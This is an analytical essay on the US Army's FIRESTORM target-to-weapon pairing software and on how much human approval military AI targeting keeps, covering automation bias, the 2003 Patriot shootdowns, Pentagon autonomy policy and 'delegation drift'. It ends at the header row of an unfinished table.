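Advance guidance works best for facts that don't change. A staff can mark a hospital on the map days ahead, but it can't know that a family will stop beside the launcher. DiNapoli gives the example of an autonomous drone following a group of enemy fighters along a city street. The drone has legal rules in its code, and it fires when the number of civilians nearby is low enough for the strike to be lawful. A person might have waited one more block, when no civilians would have been nearby. The International Committee of the Red Cross also doubts that control during development and deployment can make up for little or no control when a weapon selects and attacks its target.

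FIRESTORM always left the final approval to a person, so it needed less from the earlier stages than that drone would. But by DiNapoli's trade-off, the 2020 version still needed strong guidance and testing if that approval lasted only seconds. The nightly changes to the code left little time to test each version, and it is unclear whether commanders set the priorities. The reply explains how the Army could have controlled a finished FIRESTORM, but there is little evidence that it controlled the 2020 version this way at Yuma.

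### Training and the errors people make without software

Training could plausibly reduce automation bias, but the evidence is indirect. West Point teaches all its cadets about working with AI, and the cadets followed wrong advice less often than the civilians. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove the teaching was the reason. The cadets also differed from the civilians in skill at the task, and they took the test three years later, when AI tools were much more familiar.

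A short course might even do harm. In the nine-country experiment, reliance on AI followed a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject tend to be overconfident. Jules Hurst, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, argues that users must know roughly how accurate an algorithm is in different conditions, so that they don't give up their own judgment where the algorithm is likely to fail. For FIRESTORM's operators, that could have meant knowing how often the recognition software mistook a truck for a launcher in dust or at long range.

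Critics also have to compare a quick approval with what people do when they have more time. Murray recalled that during the Cold War, the Army considered a young tank gunner ready for battle if he could tell friend from foe on flash cards 80 percent of the time. People also reject correct information. Kahn and colleagues write that in 1988 the combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, believed otherwise and shot it down.

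Defenders of automation got their most striking numbers from the Air Force's DASH 3 trial in September 2025. Military personnel from the United States, Canada and Britain took about 19 minutes to produce plans for problems such as carrying out an airstrike or protecting a drifting ship. The Air Force judged 48 percent of those plans viable and tactically valid, compared with 97 percent of the plans from the best of six companies' AI tools, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026).

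Those figures are weak evidence of how an experienced artillery staff would perform. The organizers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems under stress, after about 20 pages of reading, and one participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training. The company behind the best tool had reformatted the briefing material so that its software could use it. The trial also compared people and software at making plans, whereas a FIRESTORM operator had to spot what was wrong with an existing plan. Still, the trial is a reason not to assume that a decision is sound because it took 19 minutes.

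### What planted errors would show

The rate at which operators rejected FIRESTORM's recommendations would not settle the dispute by itself. Suppose 5 of 100 recommendations are wrong. An operator who rejects exactly those 5 and one who rejects 5 at random both have a rejection rate of 5 percent, but the second will probably miss every error.

If testers plant the errors themselves, they can measure the share of wrong recommendations that operators reject and the share of good ones they reject by mistake. The second measure is needed because an operator who rejected every recommendation would score perfectly on the first but be useless in a battle.

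The errors should cover all four of the operator's questions. Testers could mislabel a civilian truck, move a friendly patrol close to the target, recommend an unnecessarily destructive weapon or leave out an obviously better one. Operators might catch nearly every mislabeled truck but almost none of the omitted weapons. That result would support both the Army's confidence in its people and the critics' complaint about framing.

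The test would have to be fairly large. If operators caught 10 out of 10 planted errors, their true miss rate could still be as high as about 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If they caught 60 out of 60, that upper limit would fall to about 5 percent. The errors should also be rare, since operators who meet one every few minutes will be more alert than they would be after a week of good recommendations.

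To test the effect of time, the Army could give groups of operators 5, 10, 30 or 60 seconds to review the same recommendations, and send the same faulty targets through a conventional call for fire. If operators caught as many errors in 10 seconds as the older process did in 10 minutes, a short approval would be no worse than a long one. If they caught far fewer, the Army could see how much checking it had given up to fire sooner, and how many more seconds operators would need to catch the errors they had missed.

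## The view that people should approve fewer engagements

When operators have only seconds to approve each attack, an army can give them more time or stop requiring their approval for some attacks. General Murray argued for the second option within months of the first Project Convergence, but only for attacks on machines. Osborn reported in *Autonomous Weapons May Fire Without Humans .. But Only on Defense* that Murray told a CSIS webinar on 26 January 2021 that a human might have to make the first decision against a swarm of drones, but he doubted anyone could keep up after that.

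That April, Murray developed the argument at the conference where he also predicted less time for legal advice. He described a swarm of 100 drones, some armed and others carrying sensors or jammers. Breaking Defense reported that they would fly low and jam US sensors, so the defenders would detect them late. In the fuller account by Asia Times, the swarm was already three kilometers away. Murray doubted that a person could choose which drones to hit first and then make 100 separate decisions. He also asked whether anyone needed to be in the loop when the target was a machine.

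He supported this by noting that the C-RAM gun system and the Patriot missile system could already fire automatically. He also noted that recognition software on the Army's experimental platforms could reach about 98.8 percent accuracy, while Cold War tank gunners had needed only 80 percent to qualify.

Murray kept one limit. He said a person had to be part of the decision if an attack would have a lethal effect on someone. He expected this to hold "for the near term and probably far into the future", but did not commit to it permanently.

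### A hundred decisions in under two minutes

Murray was right that nobody could approve each shot separately. A drone flying at 100 kilometers per hour covers three kilometers in 108 seconds, so one operator facing 100 drones would have about one second for each. Ten operators would have about 11 seconds per drone, but they would also have to agree on who was handling which one.

One person could still authorize the defense against the whole swarm and then watch for mistakes, which is close to what Murray suggested in January. Detecting the drones earlier would also help, since drones first seen 10 kilometers away would take six minutes to arrive.

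Removing approvals also saves little time if the weapons are the bottleneck. A gun that needs three seconds per drone can engage only 36 drones in 108 seconds, even if software makes every decision instantly. Removing approvals saves the most time when the defenders have many guns or missiles ready. With a jammer that disables a whole group at once, a single human decision may be enough.

Osborn, not Murray, suggested that software like FIRESTORM could match weapons to incoming drones. The idea is sensible, because with 100 targets software would have a much larger advantage over a person than it had at Yuma, where visitors saw two targets at a time.

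The targets that FIRESTORM paired with weapons at Yuma, by contrast, stood in for air-defense launchers, rocket launchers and other vehicles that would normally have people inside, so Murray's own limit would keep a person in each decision. They also weren't approaching the operator, so the operator could often take another minute. If approvals pile up, a headquarters can add operators or let less urgent targets wait, but a base under attack from a swarm has no time to do either.

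### What automatic defenses already do

The Army derived C-RAM from the Phalanx gun, which the Navy has used since 1980. Horowitz explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that sailors switch on the gun's automatic mode when there are too many threats to track. The Navy has recently used Phalanx in the Red Sea to protect ships from missiles fired by the Houthi movement in Yemen.

Murray said that if C-RAM senses a conflict in its radar picture, it shuts down and then re-engages once the conflict has cleared. He didn't define a conflict, but the obvious example is a friendly aircraft near the line of fire. The software therefore makes one of the most important safety checks itself, faster than a person could.

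According to an Army photo caption that Asia Times reprinted, C-RAM has made more than 375 intercepts with no friendly-fire deaths or collateral damage. That is a good record, although the Army, which owns the system, reported it. C-RAM's targets are also easy to identify, because few friendly objects look like a mortar shell on radar. Small drones are harder to identify because they fly more slowly, can turn, and share the sky with friendly drones.

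The problem is harder still for Patriot, which shoots down aircraft as well as missiles. Murray said that crews can set it to engage automatically and that a person decides whether to take it out of that mode.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On the night of 22–23 March 2003, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, found that Patriot's software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, because the jet's descent toward its airfield fitted the stored criteria. Those criteria were very broad because they covered missiles available around the world, not only those Iraq was likely to have.

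The battery's crew saw the symbol for a missile coming straight at them. The system sent the coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically but got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had lost power. The crew had about a minute to judge whether the classification was right and whether to fire in self-defense, and they fired.

The board found several reasons why the crew did not stop. Their training had concentrated on recognizing threats in general and had covered little about false alarms. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the friendly aircraft around them. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed.

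The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 decided to launch, so Breaking Defense oversimplifies when it attributes that year's deaths to batteries "on automated mode". The crew had about a minute, roughly three times as long as the Army's 20-second chain allowed for the whole process, and still accepted a wrong label.

The third death came on 2 April, when Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misidentified as a ballistic missile. In a 2005 report on Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the system's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. This made sense for the heavy missile attack that Patriot's designers expected, but in 2003 allied aircraft flew tens of thousands of sorties while Iraq fired a few dozen missiles at most. The board recommended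 giving operators more involvement and control.

These cases weaken the most important part of Murray's argument. He would let software act alone when the target is a machine, but a person or a system must first establish that it is one. In both shootdowns, the software misidentified a crewed aircraft as a missile, so a rule that protects only people the software has recognized would not have protected any of the three people aboard.

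The Tornado case does not support individual approval either. The crew's approval added almost no protection because they saw the same wrong symbol and had no independent view of the target. A working identification reply from the jet or a shared picture of the airspace would probably have helped more than asking another person to confirm the same screen.

### Comparing 98.8 percent with 80 percent

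Murray's two accuracy figures come from different tests. The gunners' flash cards showed a clear view of one vehicle at a time. He did not describe the images used to measure the software's 98.8 percent, and the Army does not appear to have published the test. The software may have been tested on harder pictures than the gunners were, or on easier ones that resembled its training data. Months earlier, Coffman had called the recognition software at Yuma brittle.

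The 80 percent was also a pass mark, so Murray compared the lowest acceptable human score with a figure that the software "can get to". A fair test would show trained gunners and the software the same vehicles under the same conditions, including dust, camouflage and partial cover.

Even if the software really is 98.8 percent accurate, many of the targets it reports could be false where real targets are rare. Suppose sensors pick up 10 enemy launchers and 990 civilian trucks, and the software is equally accurate for both. It will correctly label about 10 launchers but also mislabel about 12 trucks as launchers, so more than half of the "launchers" on the operator's screen will be trucks.

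In the same example, a person who was right 80 percent of the time would mislabel 198 trucks. If both accuracy figures had come from one test, Murray would have had a strong case for using the software to help people. He presented it in that role, saying that the algorithm "just makes a recommendation" and leaving the trigger to the gunner. The figures therefore do not support his separate argument that people should approve fewer engagements.

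### What Pentagon policy requires

Murray believed that his limit was consistent with existing policy, and Breaking Defense described keeping a human in the loop for lethal attacks as official Defense Department policy. In February 2021, Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defenses against small drones, said that policy required a person to authorize the engagement at some point and that "we don't have the authority to have a human out of the loop", even against drones. ASDNews reprinted the department's account of his remarks in *DOD Official Discusses Unmanned Aircraft Systems, Human Decision-Making, AI*.

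Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each engagement. Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive in 2023, says the office deliberately left out the words "human in the loop". The directive requires appropriate human judgment, which is a looser standard. A commander can exercise that judgment by authorizing a mission, and an operator can do so by switching on an automatic mode, without either approving each shot.

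The meaning of "appropriate" is deliberately open. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* cites a 2016 US statement to the United Nations that the right level depends on the circumstances. According to Horowitz, the US government has consistently opposed the phrase "meaningful human control" because it implies closer supervision than many existing weapons receive. Around the time of Murray's speech, the European Parliament adopted similar words in a resolution that a human must always make the decision to select and attack a target.

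Murray's exception for swarms was also already in policy. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the version in force when he spoke, allowed supervised autonomous weapons to defend crewed bases and vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. It did not allow them to select humans as targets, which is nearly the same limit that Murray set. Pelini may have been describing stricter rules of engagement, which commanders set for particular operations, or his "at some point" may have included the decision to switch the system on.

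The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target. The last column of the table shows how each class applies to a chain like FIRESTORM's, in which software recommends a howitzer and passes on the order.

| Class | Who selects the target | What it would mean for such a chain |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator selects an individual target or a specific group of targets | An operator approves the pairing before the howitzer gets the order |
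| Operator-supervised autonomous | The system selects, and an operator can step in and stop it | The order goes out unless someone cancels it |
| Autonomous | Once activated, the system selects and engages without further action by an operator | A commander switches the chain on for an area, and it orders fire at whatever fits the criteria |

The directive treats supervised weapons as a type of autonomous weapon. Its 2012 version defines selecting a target as determining that it is to be engaged. It also lets semi-autonomous systems find, identify and prioritize targets, as long as the operator decides which ones to select. At Yuma, the operator made that decision by giving approval, so the whole chain from sensor to howitzer would have been semi-autonomous, even though the directive did not cover FIRESTORM by itself.

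The phrase "specific group" could allow fewer approvals without changing the system's class. An operator could approve fire on a tank company once, and the software could then pair each of its vehicles with a weapon as it came into view. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a drone swarm after a tank formation that a scout spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the original approval still covers any tank the drones then find nearby.

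Some autonomous weapons must also pass two reviews by senior officials, one before formal development and one before units receive them. Weapons that defend bases and ships are exempt, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive most of the review process "in cases of urgent military need". The reviews are still worth having, but a department spokesperson quoted by Breaking Defense (2023) said that, as of 2019, no weapon had been required to go through them.

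### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) took effect on 25 January 2023 and was still in force when Horowitz wrote in May 2025. Human Rights Watch (2023) called it an inadequate response to the risks and noted that it revised the 2012 policy without radically changing it.

The first formal order to change the directive came on 5 June 2026, when the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary of war 90 days to update it and required yearly reviews after that. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and for systems that people can monitor and correct. It does not specify whether the update should require more or less human judgment. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that month to ask how he would limit the risks if the revision shortened testing or reduced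 operators' ability to exercise judgment.

The 90 days ended on 3 September. No public report of a new version seems to have appeared by early December, so the 2023 text probably still applied.

In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a revision of its guide to joint targeting, which covers how the services decide what to attack. The guide is not public, but Bloomberg reviewed it, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter on the future describes a shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems". This forecast authorizes nothing by itself. The chapter also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas, and a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical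 operational decisions.

A new memorandum on drone defense, the area Murray was talking about, was more restrained. It speeds up equipment approval, with legal reviews generally due within 10 days, but does not change the rules for using that equipment in operations, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*.

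Two proposals would bring software like FIRESTORM under clearer rules. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that can select targets and direct weapons without an operator should itself count as an autonomous weapon system. That definition would cover a future FIRESTORM with no approval step, but not the 2020 version. A June 2026 House draft of the annual defense bill went further and would require guidelines even for AI that only supports "weaponeering, or engagement recommendation", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Weaponeering means choosing the weapon for a target, which is what FIRESTORM did.

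### Whether an exception for machines would stay one

Critics of Murray's position can accept that software should shoot down drones without approval and still fear that the exception will spread to crewed vehicles. Once an army has a system that detects targets, pairs them with weapons and fires without approval, it may need only to change the settings to use it against crewed vehicles. The Army would already have paid for the software and trained people to supervise it. The exception could also spread in steps that each look small, first to robot vehicles, then to robot vehicles that travel with crewed ones.

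Just Security reports that Anduril's Altius drones can apparently carry out a whole mission by themselves, and that a person makes the final decision only because the company and its customers choose to operate them that way. A policy like this is easier to change than hardware. Officials' language about human approval has also loosened. DiNapoli quotes Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief AI officer, as saying in 2024 that he no longer thought it possible to have a human in the loop for every autonomous decision.

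The Army's plans now extend beyond defense. In October 2026, its acting secretary ordered faster fielding of "autonomous fires" by fiscal year 2028, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Fires include artillery, although the published summary doesn't define the term or specify who would approve a shot. The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, due to begin operating by October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) lists the command's early deadlines, which concern a commander, career fields and purchasing powers but not human approval of attacks.

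Horowitz responds that fewer approvals need not mean less responsibility. He gives the example of a future air-to-air missile that finds its own target after launch and that nobody can recall. A commander has authorized the use of force and an operator has fired the missile, so both have exercised judgment and the commander remains accountable. Testing and legal review must also show beforehand that the weapon works as intended. The history of Phalanx partly supports his view, since its automatic mode is more than 40 years old and the system is still used only for defense.

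Horowitz also expects technology to limit autonomy. He thinks autonomy is easiest to justify where the battlefield is "cleaner", as with ships or aircraft, and that an autonomous tank is among the hardest systems to build and test. By that standard, the ground targets that FIRESTORM handled should be among the last for which anyone stops requiring individual approval. But he allows that major advances in AI would change this.

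His answer is convincing about accountability but weaker about confining the exception to drones, because it depends on reviews and monitoring that have gaps. In October 2026, GAO published a survey of officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including some that identify targets automatically. Officials on three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use, KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reported. The office that manages education on the department's guidelines had filled three of its 10 authorized posts. The sample is small and some projects were at an early stage, but these safeguards would have to keep the exception from spreading.

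Phalanx has stayed within its limits partly because it is a short-range gun bolted to a ship, and changing a setting cannot turn it into an artillery network. Pairing software that serves every weapon in a brigade has no such physical limit, so the Army would have to build a limit into the software. It could, for example, design the automatic mode to accept targets only from air-defense radars and give it no connection to AFATDS. Extending the exception to artillery would then require new engineering and signed approval.

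## How much authority moved to software after 2020

General Murray argued openly for handing decisions about drone swarms to software. An army can also hand decisions to software gradually, without anyone explicitly deciding to do so, which is called delegation drift. For example, an operator might approve ten pairings an hour in one exercise and a hundred an hour a few years later, while the written rule still requires a person to approve every attack.

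Giving software more control through a declared policy is delegation, whereas drift happens without a declared policy. *The Road to Multi-Domain Operations*, a 2019 company statement from the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, calls for the human in the loop to become a human on the loop, so that commanders can oversee a battle at speeds not seen before. The statement isn't about FIRESTORM and doesn't bind the Army, but if the Army adopted that aim, its lawyers and Congress would have a text to object to. They could object to drift only after somebody compared how people used the system in different years.

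### Five signs of drift

Five changes would show up in the logs of successive exercises:

1. More functions automated: software takes over a step that a person used to perform, such as clearing the airspace.
2. Fewer approvals per engagement: one person approves where two used to, or a single approval covers a whole group of targets.
3. More approvals per person per hour: each operator handles more recommendations in the same time.
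4. A changed default: the system used to wait for approval and now acts unless someone stops it.
5. Priorities set by software: the ranking of targets comes from the program and not from guidance that a commander approved.

Most of these can happen for harmless reasons. Software that adds the missing zeros to a map coordinate automates a function without taking a decision away from anyone. A headquarters might drop one of two approvals because both officers were looking at the same image. A changed default is the hardest to see as harmless, since it moves the person from in the loop to on the loop, but it could require only a very small change to the software. For example, a timer could send the order 30 seconds after a recommendation appears unless the operator presses "reject", and the screen would look almost the same.

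The number of approvals per hour matters because it limits how long each one can take. If an operator approves R pairings an hour and does nothing else, each gets an average of at most

3,600 / R seconds

An operator who reviews 12 pairings of targets to weapons an hour has five minutes for each. At 60 an hour the operator has one minute, and at 360 the operator has 10 seconds, though a person still approves every attack. A headquarters can keep the review time from shrinking by adding people, since six operators sharing 360 pairings an hour would have a minute for each. The number of pairings is therefore of little use without the number of people who approved them.

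In the 2020 exercise, the satellite team completed about 350 runs in six weeks, or roughly eight a day shared among everyone involved, so on average the operators did not face a long queue. The pressure on them came from the goal of finishing each run quickly. Later operators would be in a much worse position if they had to work through a continuous stream of recommendations, even with the same software and rules.

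### What the Army planned for 2021

Ketula Patel, who managed FIRESTORM, expected to connect it to about 20 other systems for the 2021 exercise. AFCEA reported before the exercise that these would include the Air Force's own network for linking sensors and weapons, an Army workstation for planning air defense, and the Abrams tank. The other main changes planned were the first use by soldiers and the addition of decision nodes.

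More nodes would not by themselves have given the software more authority. Patel said the team wanted to check whether the decision tree "provided the right recommendation", so its output was still a recommendation. A program that weighs 30 factors before suggesting a howitzer has no more formal power than one that weighs a single factor, but it may have more influence because an operator would find 30 factors much harder to check.

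Her plan for FIRESTORM to predict air clearance could have moved more authority to the software. The airspace staff would still decide if the software used its prediction only to choose a weapon likely to get clearance quickly, but the software would have taken over the staff's decision if a unit fired based on the prediction. It isn't clear from the published plan which use she intended.

The 2021 plans extended the software's reach but narrowed its role in close combat, because Patel meant to keep it out of direct fire. That makes it hard to describe the year as a simple step toward automation.

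The Congressional Research Service counted about 7,000 people across the whole event, roughly 14 times its figure for 2020, and about 107 technologies in seven scenarios. Two of those scenarios would have suited FIRESTORM, one on joint fires as a crisis turned into a conflict and another on an AI-enabled attack from vehicles. Others had little to do with choosing weapons. For example, *Army's Project Convergence emphasizes importance of synced technologies* (Thompson, 2022) describes soldiers trying out a robotic vehicle for reconnaissance and resupply. The size of the exercise is therefore a poor guide to how much authority any pairing program held.

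The Congressional Research Service does not name FIRESTORM, and AFCEA's article came out before the event, so neither confirms that the software ran. It probably did, because Patel's team was well into connecting it to the other systems. But her account of soldiers' first use and extra decision nodes describes only what was planned, and nobody seems to have published what the soldiers thought of the software.

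The Army collected enough data that it could probably have measured some of the signs of drift. The Congressional Research Service put the number of data collectors at 900, about one for every eight people there. Officials at the later CSIS discussion spoke of more than 300 analysts and data collectors, perhaps counting only the central team. According to Defense Daily's *Army Details Project Convergence Data Informing Progress*, officials presented the data as evidence of progress toward a "joint integrated fire control network", which could pass information smoothly between the services. Such progress doesn't show how closely officers reviewed targets, because a network can carry targets equally well whether an officer studies each one for five minutes or five seconds.

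### From any shooter to the best shooter

The Army's aim had also changed. Murray and Hagner wrote in October 2021 that their command entered the first exercise trying to connect "any sensor, any shooter, and any C2 node", and that after the weeks at Yuma it changed the objective to "all sensors, the best shooter, and the right C2 node". A C2 (command and control) node is a command post or other place from which someone directs forces.

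Engineers can test whether they have connected any shooter by sending target data to each weapon and checking that it arrives. That goal leaves open who chooses among the weapons. The goal of finding "the best shooter" includes that choice, because somebody has to define what makes one weapon better than another. Under this new goal, commanders keep their authority only if they supply that definition, including the value of each target.

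The phrase "right C2 node" has attracted less attention but may matter more for human control, because whoever chooses the command post also chooses who approves the attack. A brigade fire support officer and a corps headquarters staff with a lawyer could decide differently about the same launcher near a village. Software that sent each target to whichever post usually answered fastest would gradually send fewer targets to the staffs that asked the most questions. Someone would still approve each attack, and the default would not change, so the only visible sign might be that a few people were approving an increasing share of the attacks.

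Murray and Hagner write that the Army must identify both the shooter and the node "at the speed of relevance", but they don't propose that software choose the command post. A person who has to make both choices within a 20-second chain has little time to think about either.

The general in charge announced the change of aim in a military journal, so the change was not itself drift. It also had an innocent explanation, since the teams had shown that they could connect sensors to weapons and then set themselves a harder problem.

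### Proving that the Army could "develop the loop"

In the same article, Murray and Hagner accept that the debate over keeping people "in" or "on" the loop is important for deciding how to use AI, but they add that "we first need to prove that we can develop the loop". This was sensible as a comment on the 2020 prototype, because an army gains little from a detailed policy for a system that may never work.

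Engineers settle much of a person's role while they are building the system. They decide whether the screen shows a second weapon, whether the operator has to open an image, what happens after a rejection, and whether the log records any of this. If the debate starts only after the system works, those choices are already in the code, and changing them will require money and retraining. Authority could start to drift to software at this stage, through engineers who were only trying to get a message from one machine to another in time for a demonstration.

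The remark is still weak evidence that authority moved. Murray and Hagner postpone the details but keep the principle that a person always decides. They also predict that future wars will be fought at machine speed and that armies able to fight that fast will have a decisive advantage. An officer who believed this would find it hard to defend a slow approval process, and Murray and Hagner don't explain how the Army would protect one.

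### The two algorithms of 2022

British and Australian forces joined the exercise for the first time in October 2022. *Massing all combat power at one time* (Heininger, 2022) describes two scenarios, one modeled on the Pacific and the other on Europe, but concentrates on the network that connected the three armies and doesn't mention FIRESTORM. The exercise's leaders wanted each country to be confident enough to fire on data from another country's sensor. The person approving an attack would then have to trust a source they may know little about, which means trusting an ally as much as a program. Captain Joseph McClain, a network engineer with the 82nd Airborne Division, said the purpose was to give the commander information to act on without "the classic telephone game".

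Lieutenant General Thomas Todd, chief innovation officer at Army Futures Command, told reporters that month that two AI algorithms would become programs of record, but he would not name them. DefenseScoop's *Army planning to transition two AI algorithms to programs of record* (2022) called them "increment 1 sensor-to-shooter algorithms" that would help the Army identify, target and engage enemy equipment. DefenseScoop first linked them to a new trial for companies' technology, then issued a correction the next day saying they came from the 2021 exercise. An Army spokesperson also told Breaking Defense (2022) that they came from that exercise.

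FIRESTORM was probably one of the two. Less than three weeks earlier, Todd had discussed it and another program, Rainmaker, in an interview for The National Interest's *Rainmaker* (2022). He said the Army had put innovation money into Rainmaker to integrate sensors and had begun "an acceleration effort with Firestorm, which is linking shooters". That role fits the description of a sensor-to-shooter algorithm well.

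Rainmaker is a less convincing candidate for the other place. Todd called it a reference architecture, a common design that other developers build to, and it mainly let different systems share data, which is not much like an algorithm for identifying and engaging the enemy. Aided target recognition would fit the word "identify" better, and SHOT, the Army's other program for matching weapons to targets in 2020, would fit "sensor-to-shooter" as well as FIRESTORM does. The Army has not confirmed any of these.

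Making FIRESTORM a program of record could have strengthened human control, even though more soldiers would have used it. The Army would have had to write down what the software must do, and it could have required an approval step, a list of alternatives or a minimum standard for identifying targets. Outside testers could then have checked the software against those requirements.

Todd's plan for upgrades could have worked against this. He told reporters that the laboratories could keep investing in "what's next in those AI algorithms" while the Army fielded the existing versions. Regular updates often make software safer, but they can also change which target the program ranks first or which weapon it recommends. Soldiers who learned to trust one version would be approving the recommendations of another, even though no commander had decided to change the priorities. To prevent this, the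 Army could run every new version on the same set of old targets and show commanders where the pairings differed.

Todd expected the transition "in the next fiscal year". DefenseScoop noted that he did not say whether he meant fiscal 2023 or 2024, and it is unclear whether either algorithm made the transition.

### What happened to FIRESTORM

The latest dated public description of FIRESTORM seems to be Graham's from January 2023, which followed a meeting between the Army and industry in Nashville the month before. Graham wrote that the software "will pair" sensors with weapons, and the future tense suggests that ordinary brigades were not yet using it. Its last documented use was in the demonstrations of September 2020, though it probably appeared again in 2021.

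The Army probably did not later issue the software widely under its original name. Heininger opened a December 2025 article, *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*, by saying there were "no algorithms in foxholes – yet", and wrote that AI's effect on front-line soldiers and commanders was still taking shape. Patel had wanted FIRESTORM to serve individual tank crews, and an Army writer would have been unlikely to begin that way if it had reached many of them. A few units could still have had the software, since the line is a publicist's opening and not an inventory.

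The Army may have absorbed FIRESTORM into other software, possibly under another name. Murray and Hagner describe it as government-owned, so the Army could have reused the code without buying a license from a company. The Army was also developing other software for directing fires, which could have used the code. Alternatively, the Army may have dropped the program when money or attention moved elsewhere. Some reuse seems a little more likely than complete abandonment, because the Army was paying to accelerate the work in late 2022, but there is no firm evidence for either.

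If the Army dropped FIRESTORM, the software never had the chance to gain authority in ordinary units. If its code continued inside another program, the approvals relevant to delegation drift are now the ones in that program.

### The systems that took over the work

The fourth main exercise, Capstone 4, took place at Camp Pendleton and the National Training Center in California (McClenachan, Gwinn and McFillin, *Operational Maneuver Enabling C5ISR to Advance Mission Control*, 2024). Capstone 5 followed in 2025. It is unclear what software matched targets to weapons at either event, or how many approvals each attack needed.

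A photograph from the 2025 exercise, in *Project Convergence Capstone 5* (McGinley, 2025), shows an Autonomous Multi-Domain Launcher at Fort Irwin in March. If a launcher has no crew aboard, the Army must either have someone make the gun chief's safety check remotely or drop the check. The photograph doesn't show which the Army did, but removing the crew could reduce the number of human checks without any change to the pairing software.

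The Army is replacing AFATDS, the artillery software that FIRESTORM passed its orders to, with a new version called the Artillery Execution Suite (AXS). *AFATDS Gets an Upgrade* (Kress and Castillo, 2025) describes soldiers of the 10th Mountain Division's artillery using AXS. In May 2025, AXS completed its first end-to-end test of a fire mission, using a rocket launcher. According to the U.S. Army's *Army's developing Artillery Execution Suite completes first end-to-end fires thread*, AXS can "automate fires execution".

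In artillery, "execution" in that phrase more naturally means computing a mission and sending it to the launcher than deciding to fire, and AFATDS already automated much of that work. In the same article, Master Sergeant Alexis Rodriguez said AXS was significantly faster than AFATDS but kept a familiar look on important screens, including the guidance screen. Commanders' priorities entered AFATDS as guidance, so the guidance screen in AXS suggests that they still enter the software this way. This is weak evidence, because AXS could rank targets very differently while keeping a familiar screen.

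AXS is due to work with another new program, the Joint Targeting Integrated Command and Coordination Suite, which replaces an aging system for managing fire support across the services. According to HigherGov's *Joint Targeting Integrated Command and Coordination Suite (JTIC2S)*, the Army requested $28.6 million for the suite in fiscal 2025 under its own budget line. A separate budget line is one mark of a program of record that FIRESTORM lacked in 2020.

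The largest effort is Next Generation Command and Control. The Army intends it to give units shared data, applications and communications. ExecutiveGov reports a request of $3.8 billion for fiscal 2027, up from $3 billion the year before. In early 2026, the Army used the system in Cross Domain Fires, an experiment centered on Fort Sill, Oklahoma. Whetston (2026), in *CDF 26 Furthers Army Fires Transformation*, counts about 55 technologies at Fort Sill and the linked sites, some of them only simulated.

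During that experiment, Army aviation at Yuma passed targeting data to an artillery unit at Fort Sill, more than 900 miles away. Whetston calls this the first major live proof that Next Generation Command and Control works across such distances. The Army had already sent targets over a longer route in 2020, from Washington State to Yuma, but through a network that its own director called improvised. This time the data went through a system the Army intended to issue to its forces.

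Whetston does not say who chose the weapon at Fort Sill, who approved it or how many targets each person handled. He does mention role players in the fires cell (the team that coordinates artillery and other weapons) and a special group that made sure they got the data they needed, so people had some part in the missions. But the measurements he describes assessed how well systems passed data and made the chain from target to weapon more responsive.

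DVIDS's *CDF CFWE tackles DDIL, Interoperability to execute Fires* uses the phrase "human-in-the-loop" about the aviation part of the same experiment. The phrase almost certainly has the meaning used in simulation work, a trial in which real people take part alongside computer models, rather than human approval of attacks. The article describes combining live systems with human-in-the-loop efforts to reduce technical risk before larger trials. The phrase therefore doesn't show who could authorize a shot.

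The clearest case of software taking over another function comes from the laboratory that built FIRESTORM. Barth (June 2026) reported in *Army Armaments Center develops new counter-UAS capability* that the center's automated fire control could defeat drones from a remote weapon station on a moving vehicle. In 2020, FIRESTORM could turn a similar gun toward a target, and the gunner then aimed it. The newer software apparently does more of the aiming. However, it is a separate project, and it targets drones, for which Murray had already asked for fewer human decisions, so it does not show that the same change happened in artillery.

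Palantir's Maven Smart System may be a more important case than any of these. Military headquarters use it to combine data from many sensors and manage targets, and the number of approvals per person could rise fastest in a headquarters with hundreds of targets. Neither the 2020 evidence nor Whetston's account of the 2026 experiment covers Maven. What happened to FIRESTORM doesn't show how frequent Maven's approvals are or how long they take, so it is unclear whether authority has moved there.

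### The signs year by year

In the table, "gap" means that the accounts described above leave the point open. It does not mean that nothing changed.

| Year | Functions automated | Approvals per engagement | Approvals per person per hour | Default | Who set priorities |
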